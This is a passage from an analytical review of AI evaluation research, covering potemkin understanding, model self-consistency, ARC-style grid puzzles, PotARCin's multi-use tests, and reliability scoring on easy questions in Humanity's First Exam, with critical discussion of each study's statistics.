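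Researchers could obtain such a baseline by adapting the design of *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025), which gave the same questions about algorithms to computer-science students and several versions of ChatGPT. For an algorithm that finds the largest number that divides two others, the questions range from working out an easy case to writing code, explaining the method to a beginner and predicting the effect of changing it. The analysis left out students who said they did not understand their algorithm, much as the potemkin rate leaves out concepts a model cannot define. Using this design with the 32 concepts would show how often people who can define a concept fail to use it.

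To address the concern about definitions, Mancoridis and colleagues tried larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model also answered ten further classification questions correctly. The share of concepts counted as understood rose from 0.19 with a definition alone to 0.40 with a definition and four classifications, which they call a modest gain.

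However, ten right answers in a row is a strict requirement. If a model has an 85% chance of classifying each example correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. At 95%, it will do so about 60% of the time. A model could therefore score 0.19 even if it classifies most examples correctly.

The framework makes no allowance for slips. It treats an interpretation as a function, which always gives the same answer to the same text, so a single slip makes the interpretation wrong. People miscount syllables too. If each miscount were a separate human interpretation, F_h would contain countless functions that are correct almost everywhere, and no short exam could rule them all out. The framework has to ignore people's slips for keystone sets to exist, so a fair comparison should also ignore models' slips. Asking each question several times would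 help separate stable misunderstandings from inconsistency between runs.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Someone who believes that a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern is wrong but consistent, and will accept the poems they write. To test whether models are consistent in this way, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce true and false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own example was a true instance. The nine included two further reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. The overall self-contradiction score was 0.22. This score is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time.

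An automated test used questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and also write a slightly wrong answer to each. The same model then graded the answers, and every unexpected grade counted as a failure. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that two people are third cousins if a grandfather of one person's father and a grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. The answer is correct, but the model rejected it when grading.

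Mancoridis and colleagues describe the result, 0.62, as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. An unexpected grade means something went wrong in either the answer or the grading, and the test misses cases where the model approves its own wrong answer. But 0.62 is double the share of trials with an unexpected grade, so the argument shows only that at least 31% of trials contained an error. Some of those errors may have come from slips or badly worded questions, so the rate of misunderstanding could be lower still.

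The two tests also rank the models very differently. This table gives the plain percentages for some of them:

| Model | Contradicted its own example | Gave its own answer an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 33% |

The correlation between the two measures across the nine models is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but there is no evidence here that the two tests measure the same weakness. Consistency also does not guarantee understanding, since DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted its own examples but failed 52% of the editing tasks.

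### Several mechanisms in one model

GPT-4o knew the rhyme scheme and knew that "out" does not rhyme with "soft", but did not use this knowledge when it completed the verse. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that "potemkin" is the wrong word for this, because there is knowledge behind the façade. The paper describes language models as "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer and may support, replace or drown out one another.

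In people, the abilities to explain a task, carry it out and spot mistakes in it usually go together. In a model, separate mechanisms may support them. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, a valid method taught in schools but not the one it used.

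On this view, a model may fail to use a concept for several reasons:

- It has no sound mechanism for the task.
- It has one, but the question does not activate it.
- The mechanism is active but receives a garbled version of the case, as when the taxi model lost track of its position on a largely accurate map.
- The mechanism works, but others outweigh it.
- The model has too little computation to finish the task.

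Researchers have found models that have a sound mechanism for a task but still make mistakes because other mechanisms interfere. For example, some models have a mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms respond to whether its statements are plausible. These models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that starts from "All apples are vegetations" than a valid one about edible fruit. In an experiment on balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

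None of this evidence concerns the ABAB verse. Queloz and Beckmann say that GPT-4o's answers alone cannot show whether it lacked a mechanism for applying the scheme or had one that other mechanisms overrode. To support their account of this case, researchers would have to find a mechanism that represents the required rhyme while the model completes the verse, and show that strengthening it, or weakening the mechanisms competing with it, produces a rhyming word. If they found no such mechanism, or if strengthening it made no difference, the potemkin interpretation would gain support. GPT-4o's internal workings are not public, so outside researchers would need an open model that makes the same mistake.

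An easier test is to allow more reasoning effort. If a model has the necessary mechanisms but fails to coordinate them, writing out intermediate steps should often help. Existing results are mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, had a lower potemkin rate than DeepSeek-V3 for classifying (0.47 against 0.57) but a higher one for editing (0.52 against 0.36). These are different models, so a better test would vary the reasoning effort of a single model.

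The two sides disagree less than their terms suggest. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound mechanism controls the output. By that definition, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft". Both papers therefore deny that a model that defines a concept well can be assumed to use it well. But Mancoridis and colleagues treat a failure to use the concept as evidence that the apparent understanding was an illusion, while Queloz and Beckmann think the model may have real but poorly coordinated abilities.

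This difference matters in practice because a developer who believes that an ability is missing should teach it, while one who believes that other mechanisms override it may only need to train the model to use it. As in the grammar disputes, researchers can test the second view only where they can look for the hidden mechanism and could fail to find it.

### What people infer from a single answer

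Users see a few of a model's answers, rarely a definition followed by a test, and decide what else to trust the model with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these decisions. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses about questions from 79 tasks.

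For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom should hardly affect beliefs about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds. They trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates. Given one case where people revised and one where they did not, it identified which was which 81% of the time, so people generalise in fairly regular ways. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

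These inferences can make a more capable model worse in practice. In one of the paper's examples, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. If users rely on the first model only for arithmetic, all its answers will be right. If they see the second do well and rely on it equally for all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

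To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them by how well people's predicted expectations matched their answers. The score for each question is

ℓ = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is the probability of success that people would expect after seeing the model's answer to another question. A larger α gives more weight to the model's errors and corresponds to a cautious user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The researchers divided the average score by its maximum, so perfect expectations would score 1.

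| Model | User who requires 50% confidence | User who requires 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for the less cautious user and lowest for the more cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. GPT-4's lead for the less cautious user is substantial, but all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 for the more cautious one. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. Scores in this range mean that people would have given any of the models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The evidence that people overestimate models on the questions they fail is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people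 overestimate GPT-4 the most.

The expectations in this comparison came from BERT, and the original participants had judged hypothetical, unnamed models. People who have since used chatbots for years may generalise differently. But the study contains real cases of the inference that keystone sets are supposed to justify. In one, Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about what Hume considered the basis of morality. People who saw a right answer to that question became more confident that the model could tell which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing someone in the heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school, but Llama-2 70B got this second question wrong.

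## Grid puzzles and the rule behind the answer

In one puzzle, each example shows a grid of coloured shapes and then the same grid without its top and bottom shapes. The solver has to change a new grid in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated rule was instead to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. That rule fits every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. On another grid it might have given the right answer, and a tester who looked only at the answer would then have credited Gemini with working out that the top and bottom shapes should be removed.

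### Coloured grids as numbers

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced puzzles of this kind in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids that follow the same rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a test grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

Chollet built the puzzles on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes objects, number and simple geometry. Solvers should also prefer a simple rule to a complicated one. He tried to keep these assumptions close to what people are born with, and argued that ARC could therefore compare the general intelligence of people and machines fairly.

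People see the puzzles as coloured pictures, but models usually receive rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 4 for yellow and so on. The digits are only labels, but unlike colours, they have an order, and each is odd or even.

In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (the original puzzles), 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments with no stated rules. The ARC-AGI-3 score came from a setup that lets the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 70.3% for the standard setup.

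### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues designed a set of puzzles easier than ARC's, partly because ARC might be too hard to be useful for research. The 480 new puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below".

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these puzzles to three models and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. For comparison, they used unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people had also written down their rules. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or one that did not fit them. When four of them judged the same 192 rules independently, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

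The table shows the results for models that received digits and could run Python code. The last three columns cover only puzzles with a correct grid.

| Solver | Right grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 9% | 9% |
| People | 73% | 91% | 4% | 5% |

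In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the rarest values and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer on the test grid. To take an invented example, if the colours in a row have the codes 2, 5 and 8, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 2, 8, the intended answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

The human figure of 91% leaves out the 19% of cases where the person's rule was missing or too unclear to judge. The figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's, if none of those people had found the intended rule, and 93% if all of them had. People who solved a puzzle but wrote no usable rule may have been in a hurry, so the true figure is probably closer to 93%, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

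A second difficulty is that people saw colours, so they could not have used the number codes. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. They reply that they are disputing whether a high score shows humanlike reasoning, as researchers have inferred from models that received digits. Their argument against that inference holds, but it does not show how much of the gap between people and models comes from the format.

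Some of o3's results suggest that the format matters. When o3 received pictures and could not run code, it solved only 59 puzzles across two runs, one at low and one at medium reasoning effort. For four of those puzzles (7%), it gave a rule that fitted the examples but was not the intended one. When the puzzles were given as digits, the shares at the same two settings were 19% and 22%. The 59 puzzles were probably among the easiest, which may also explain the difference.

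Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on the original ARC puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), replacing each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "#". Over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the digits. It may have used their numerical properties, or just had more practice with grids written in digits. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would separate these explanations, because the grids would still consist of digits. A model that uses the intended rule should give the same coloured grid after every shuffle, while one that relies on the digits' numerical order often would not.

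### Did the models use the rules they stated?

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, as happened when Claude explained how it added numbers. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model gave with it. When the grids were written as digits, the rule matched for 98% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

Correct grids add little to this evidence, since a model could solve a puzzle one way and then describe any rule that fits. Wrong grids are more informative, because a model that states an odd rule and produces the grid it implies has probably followed that rule. About a quarter of o3's grids were wrong. Even if every grid that didn't match o3's stated rule was wrong, roughly nine in ten of the wrong grids would still have matched.

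When o3 was given the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid for about 94 of them. Following the rule exactly would have given the right grid, so a strict comparison would count all of these as mismatches. The match rate of 97% allows at most a dozen or so, which means the researchers must have counted some grids as matching despite errors. The rates therefore show that a model's rule and grid usually reflect the same idea, not that the model applied the rule correctly to every cell.

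### Finding the rule without drawing the answer

Scores were far lower when the grids were shown as pictures instead of digits. Even with Python, o3 got 29% of the grids right, Claude 7% and Gemini 6%. But all three stated the intended rule more often, with o3 doing so on 40% of the puzzles, Claude on 14% and Gemini on 24%. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or gave a colour the wrong number. Reading the picture and writing out every cell are auxiliary demands, so the score with pictures underestimates how often the models found the rule, whereas the score with digits overestimates it.

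Beger and colleagues suspect that large answers are hard for models in either format. With digits, o3 beat people on counting puzzles (80% to 61%), where the answer is often a single row or column. It did much worse than people on puzzles about removing stray cells (47% to 89%), where the solver has to copy the rest of the grid.

That pattern may depend on the particular puzzles and models. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and gave them to other models. No model exceeded 33% on counting, while the best reached 59% on removing stray cells.

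Mondorf and colleagues also used ten test grids for each rule, because a wrong rule that happens to work on one grid will probably fail on another. Their most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of single grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If each grid had an independent 63% chance of success, a model would get all ten right only 1% of the time. If a model instead solved either all ten grids for a rule or none, it would get all ten right 63% of the time. The result lies between these extremes, so the models often solved some grids for a rule and failed others.

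### Five uses of one rule

Testers can also change what they ask a model to do with the rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea of potemkin understanding to ARC, using two kinds of program for each puzzle. A generator creates new pairs of grids that follow the rule. A verifier calculates the output that the rule requires for any input grid, so a computer can check answers that nobody wrote down in advance.

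A generator can produce puzzles that differ too much from the examples. In one puzzle, the grids are three by three, and each row has one grey cell whose position determines the row's new colour. One existing generator applies a broader version of this rule to grids of varying width, divided into three regions. The broader rule fits the examples, but a solver would have little reason to guess it. Beger and colleagues therefore chose generators that stay close to the original examples. When they tested the models' programs on the broader versions of the puzzles, only about 3% passed.

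For each puzzle, a model had to do the following, each in a separate conversation:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule, with all five decisions right
- create a new pair that follows the rule
- repair a pair that breaks the rule
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The researchers tested five models on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, twice each, mostly at low reasoning effort. The table's third column is the plain average of a model's success rates on the five uses. The last column, which Beger and colleagues call the independence baseline, is the product of the five rates. It gives the share of puzzles on which a model would pass all five uses if its successes were independent.

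| Model | Standard test | Average of the five uses | All five uses passed | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 83% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 79% | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% | 47% | 34% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 62% | 21% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 73% | 39% | 20% |

The models passed all five uses 25 to 52 points less often than they passed the standard test.

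### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

A large drop would occur even if the five uses were no harder than the standard test. A model with an 80% chance of success on each of five independent uses will pass all five only about 33% of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Every model scored 7 to 19 points above its independence baseline, because a puzzle that is easy in one use tends to be easy in all five.

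The averages remove the effect of requiring five successes at once. By this measure, four models score 3 to 11 points lower than on the standard test, and Kimi scores 10 points higher, so most of the headline drop comes from counting a puzzle as failed if the model fails at any one use. The averages are also an imperfect comparison, because the researchers checked some uses more strictly than others. A program had to work on about 300 grids, while working backwards required only one right answer.

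The new ranking is harder to explain away. Kimi scored lowest on the standard test, 24 points below Claude, but passed all five uses about as often as Claude did. A developer who chose a model by its standard score would have missed this.

Beger and colleagues also asked whether five different uses reveal more failures than five attempts at the same use. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses and tested it ten more times on each. Trying each of five different uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating one use five times did so in 20.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1 to 10.5 percentage points.

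This direction is expected whenever the uses differ in difficulty. Suppose a model fails one use half the time and never fails the other four. Trying all five once will expose a failure 50% of the time. Picking one use at random and repeating it five times will expose a failure only about 19% of the time, because four times out of five the tester will pick a use that never fails. It therefore makes sense to try different uses when nobody knows which one is weak, but the result does not show that the model's grasp of the rule was inconsistent. The advantage also depended mostly on the task of creating a new pair. Without that task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

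### Correct programs and wrong answers

Beger and colleagues claim that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program solved all the original examples and the test grid, they compared it with the model's other answers. Those answers agreed with the program 99.1% of the time when they were right, but only 21.1% of the time when they were wrong.

But a correct program rejects any pair of grids that breaks the rule, so a model that accepts such a pair necessarily disagrees with its own program. If the programs were perfect, agreement would be 0%. Agreement was 21.1% because "correct" here means only that the program passed the original examples and test grid. In these cases, the program and the wrong answer depart from the intended rule in the same way, so the model may have been applying an unintended rule consistently.

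About 5% of the wrong answers in yes-or-no decisions agreed with the model's own program, compared with 37% in newly created pairs and 52% in attempts to work backwards.

According to the published counts, models answered wrongly after writing a correct program in 1,832 of 20,626 cases, or 8.9%. Excluding wrong answers that agree with the program, models contradicted themselves in about 7% of cases. The error rate by model ranges from 6% for Gemini to 17% for MiniMax.

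Models also made fewer errors on the other tasks when they had written a correct program. When creating a new pair, they failed 16% of the time if their program was correct and 24% overall. When working backwards, they failed 10% of the time if it was correct and 15% overall. This may be partly because puzzles that are easy to program are easy in other ways too.

The models used the rule in a new conversation each time, so they had to work it out again from the examples. A failure rate of 7% is therefore less notable than it would be for someone who had just written down the rule. Giving a model the program it wrote and asking the same questions would show whether it fails to apply a rule or finds a different rule the second time.

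### Fifty new puzzles

Developers had trained some of these models on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and Beger and colleagues think the others had probably seen them too. So they wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC. The models' scores on the standard test fell to between 17% and 64%, and they passed all five uses on only 1% to 8% of the puzzles.

Arithmetic again explains much of the lower figure, because a model can't pass all five uses more often than it passes the hardest one. Claude passed all five 8% of the time but averaged 47% across them. Writing a program was the hardest use for every model, with success rates of 6% to 25%. Some of the other scores were close to those of a trivial strategy. Rejecting every pair would have passed the yes-or-no task on 16% of the puzzles, while Gemini passed it on 19% and MiniMax on 14%.

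The new puzzles also have no formal human baseline. Each author showed a puzzle to colleagues on the team, usually two or three, and the team kept it if at least one of them produced the right grid. The colleagues could try more than once, and nobody recorded how long they took. This shows that the puzzles can be solved, but not how often an ordinary person would solve them. The team's impression was that their difficulty fell between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The fall in scores could therefore come from harder puzzles, the models' familiarity with the old ones, or both. GSM1k avoided this uncertainty for school maths with a timed human trial.

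No one attempted the five uses on either set of puzzles. People got 73% of the grids right in ConceptARC, which its makers designed to be easy. Someone with a 73% chance of passing each of five independent uses would pass all five 21% of the time, about as often as MiniMax did on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Many people cannot write Python, so a fair human version of the first use would have to accept a rule in words.

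### Unintended rules that work

A few examples never determine a rule completely, and Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules in the ConceptARC study incorrect. Dismissing such a rule just because people would not use it would be anthropocentric bias. But a rule can fit the examples and still fail on the next grid. Converting the published percentages for o3, Gemini and Claude on grids written as digits into counts shows how often each kind of rule led to the right answer.

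| Rule the model stated | Puzzles | Right grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 772 | 89% |
| Unintended, but fits the examples | 312 | 51% |
| Does not fit the examples | 314 | 22% |

When models used unintended rules that fitted the examples, they produced the right grid only about half the time. Puzzle difficulty may explain part of the gap, since models probably turn to odd rules when they miss the obvious one. The designers' rule also determines which grid counts as right, so some grids marked wrong may be reasonable continuations of the examples. But people usually found the designers' rule, which suggests the rule was not arbitrary.

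The unintended rules also vary widely in quality. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. People are more likely to see inside and outside at a glance. An area is outside a closed shape if a path leads from it to the edge of the grid without crossing the shape. Gemini's rule therefore expresses the same concept in other terms and should work on new grids. Calling it a failure of abstraction would penalise Gemini for using a different method from the one people would likely use.

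Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in an overlapping stack was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule is less reliable. It often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the one below, but it would fail if a thin, sparse shape were at the top. Rules that depend on colour codes are worse still, since they can fail when someone only renumbers the colours. Both kinds of rule are defective because they break when the tester changes something irrelevant to the intended rule. A generator can produce many such changes, so testers don't need to judge a rule by how human it sounds.

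Whether a non-human rule is a drawback also depends on its use. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable in scientific data, such as protein sequences, but argue that models need to grasp human abstractions to explain their reasoning to people and work with them.

Models may also have stable abstractions that differ from the ones the puzzle designers chose. Mondorf and colleagues found that the models' internal representations grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, and less by concepts such as "inside and outside". An independent annotator had matched 97% of the puzzles to the intended concept, but was choosing from a list of the 16 concepts. Someone free to sort the puzzles in any way might also have grouped the ones with moving objects together.

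## Easy questions asked repeatedly and in close variants

Someone who can count the mugs in a photograph can usually count them again the next day, and can count the mugs in a similar photograph too, so examiners seldom ask a person the same easy question twice. A language model may give a different answer each time, fail on the similar photograph, or do badly on a question that most people find easy.

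*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested for all of this with 544 questions in 20 categories. More than half of the questions include an image. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

### Choosing and checking the questions

The researchers wrote questions that should be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They kept a question, called a seed, only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each seed and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This produced 315 families of five questions.

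Four people answered each seed independently, without calculators or other tools. The researchers dropped a family if fewer than three of the four people solved its seed. They also removed families with ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task, and cut one variant from each remaining family. The final test has 136 families, each with one seed and three variants.

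These variants differ from one another more than template-based maths problems do, where only names and numbers change. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. Its variants ask about the third letters, the vowels and the second consonants, each with a new picture. A person would see these as the same kind of task, but some pictures may be harder to read than others.

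### Scoring repeated tries

Each model answered every question six times, without seeing its earlier answers. If c of the six answers are correct, the three basic scores are:

pass@1 = c / 6

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Pass@1 is the chance that one try succeeds, pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds, and pass^4 is the chance that all four succeed.

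Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of its six tries. There are 15 ways to pick four tries from six. Every pick includes a correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five picks leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

| Correct tries out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

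Family pass^4 is the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 tries, four at each of the family's four questions. It is calculated by multiplying the four questions' pass^4 scores. A model that answers three of the questions perfectly and the fourth correctly five times out of six scores only 33% for that family. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 tries succeeds.

### Results for 18 models

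The table shows the five best models and four of the others, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | One try (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) | All 16 in a family (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
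| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 85.8% when all 16 tries must succeed. Family pass@4 is at least 98.5% for all 18 models.

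Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strictest score. Refusals account for a little of this increase. Opus refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting its refusals as correct would raise its strictest score to 67.4%. Most of the increase comes from multiplying success rates. If success on one question in a family were independent of success on the others, the expected family scores would be 0.975⁴, or about 90%, for Astra and 0.878⁴, or about 59%, for Opus. The strictest score therefore magnifies a difference already present in the simpler scores, but it still matters to anyone who needs a long series of easy steps completed without a mistake.

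### Errors with pictures and text

To find out why models failed, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer from each model for each question that model missed. By its count, 73% of these answers came from misreading a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of cases, the answer was nearly right, for example off by one. In 16%, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another.

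These shares are approximate. The researchers spot-checked the labels but did not have people label the answers independently. Gemini 4 Carbon, used as a second judge, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The shares also reflect weak models more than strong ones, because GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite produced a third of all the wrong answers and GPT-6.2 Astra only about 1%.

About 8% of wrong answers fitted a more familiar question than the one asked. Some models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed its key condition. Similarly, GPT-4 did better on common ciphers than on rare ones. Other models accepted a false premise, and so did people. Three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

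More reasoning effort helped much more with maths and symbol tasks, which are mostly text, than with picture tasks. The table gives family pass^4 for three models.

| Model | Maths and symbols, low effort | Maths and symbols, high effort | Vision, low effort | Vision, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
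| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Averaged over all 18 models, high effort added 28.5 points on tasks about following strict instructions but only 1.9 points on counting objects. This is probably because intermediate text lets a model check a calculation but not recover a detail it misread in the picture. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's drop on vision may be partly chance, since there are only 51 vision families.

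The gains can come without long reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per answer at high effort and 14 at low effort. A tester who allowed only 14 would have badly underestimated its ability to do easy maths.

### Missing abilities and unreliable ones

A model may fail an easy question because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't always use it. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability, because they get at least one try right in almost every family. But one correct try per family is a very lenient standard. A model would score 100% on family pass@4 even if it could never answer three of a family's questions and got the fourth right only half the time. A model can also pass by luck. If it guesses among three plausible counts, at least one of four guesses will be right 80% of the time.

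The pattern of failures within families is better evidence. A model that could not count at all should fail all four questions in a counting family. Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass^4 of 93.8%. If its failures always came in whole families, its family score would also be 93.8%, and if failures on different questions were independent, it would be 77.4%. The actual score is 80.5%, so failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question, and the model solved the other three on all six tries.

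This is evidence against the models lacking the ability entirely, but it does not show that they fail at random. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.9% when one success in four tries is enough and 97.5% when all four tries must succeed, so repeating a question hardly changes its result. It almost always fails about 11 of the 544 questions and almost always solves the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is far less consistent, and its two scores differ by 31 points. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half comes from questions that it sometimes solved.

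Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 tries on that variant, but only 11 of 324 on the other three questions. Independent errors would not cluster like this, so something about that variant must be hard for models in general.

An ability may therefore be narrower than its name suggests. A model may count separate objects correctly but miscount keys bunched on a ring, so neither "it can count" nor "it cannot count" describes it well. Researchers could test whether the bunching causes the error by spreading out the same keys in an otherwise identical picture. The existing variants cannot isolate the cause because they change several details at once.

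Small models give the clearest examples of an ability that a model has but does not use. The judge found 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

### What people and models find hard

People and models also had trouble with different kinds of question. People solved 76% of the maths and symbol seed questions, while the models averaged 98%. On the vision seed questions, people solved 84% and the models averaged 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

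The two sets of figures cover different questions, because people answered all 315 original seeds and the models answered only the 136 that passed the checks. However, the five models used to select the seeds had trouble with the same broad categories across all 315, so removing the other questions probably does not explain the reversal.

Selecting questions because a model failed them might have created some of the −0.64 correlation between human and model accuracy across categories. Suppose models can already do nearly every simple sum but often miscount objects in simple pictures. A writer who needs a question that some model fails can use a simple picture, but must make a sum longer or trickier, which also leads people to make more mistakes. People would then do worse in the categories where models are strong, even if both found the same ordinary questions hard. Kelly and colleagues caution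 against comparing absolute accuracy for a related reason, but this selection can also change how the categories rank. Testing people and models on questions written without this filter would show how much of the correlation it created.

Studies that started from other questions found weak or moderate agreement. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six cognitive tasks, and tasks that were harder for children tended to be harder for models. Within each task, correlations across individual questions were mostly positive but small. People were relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

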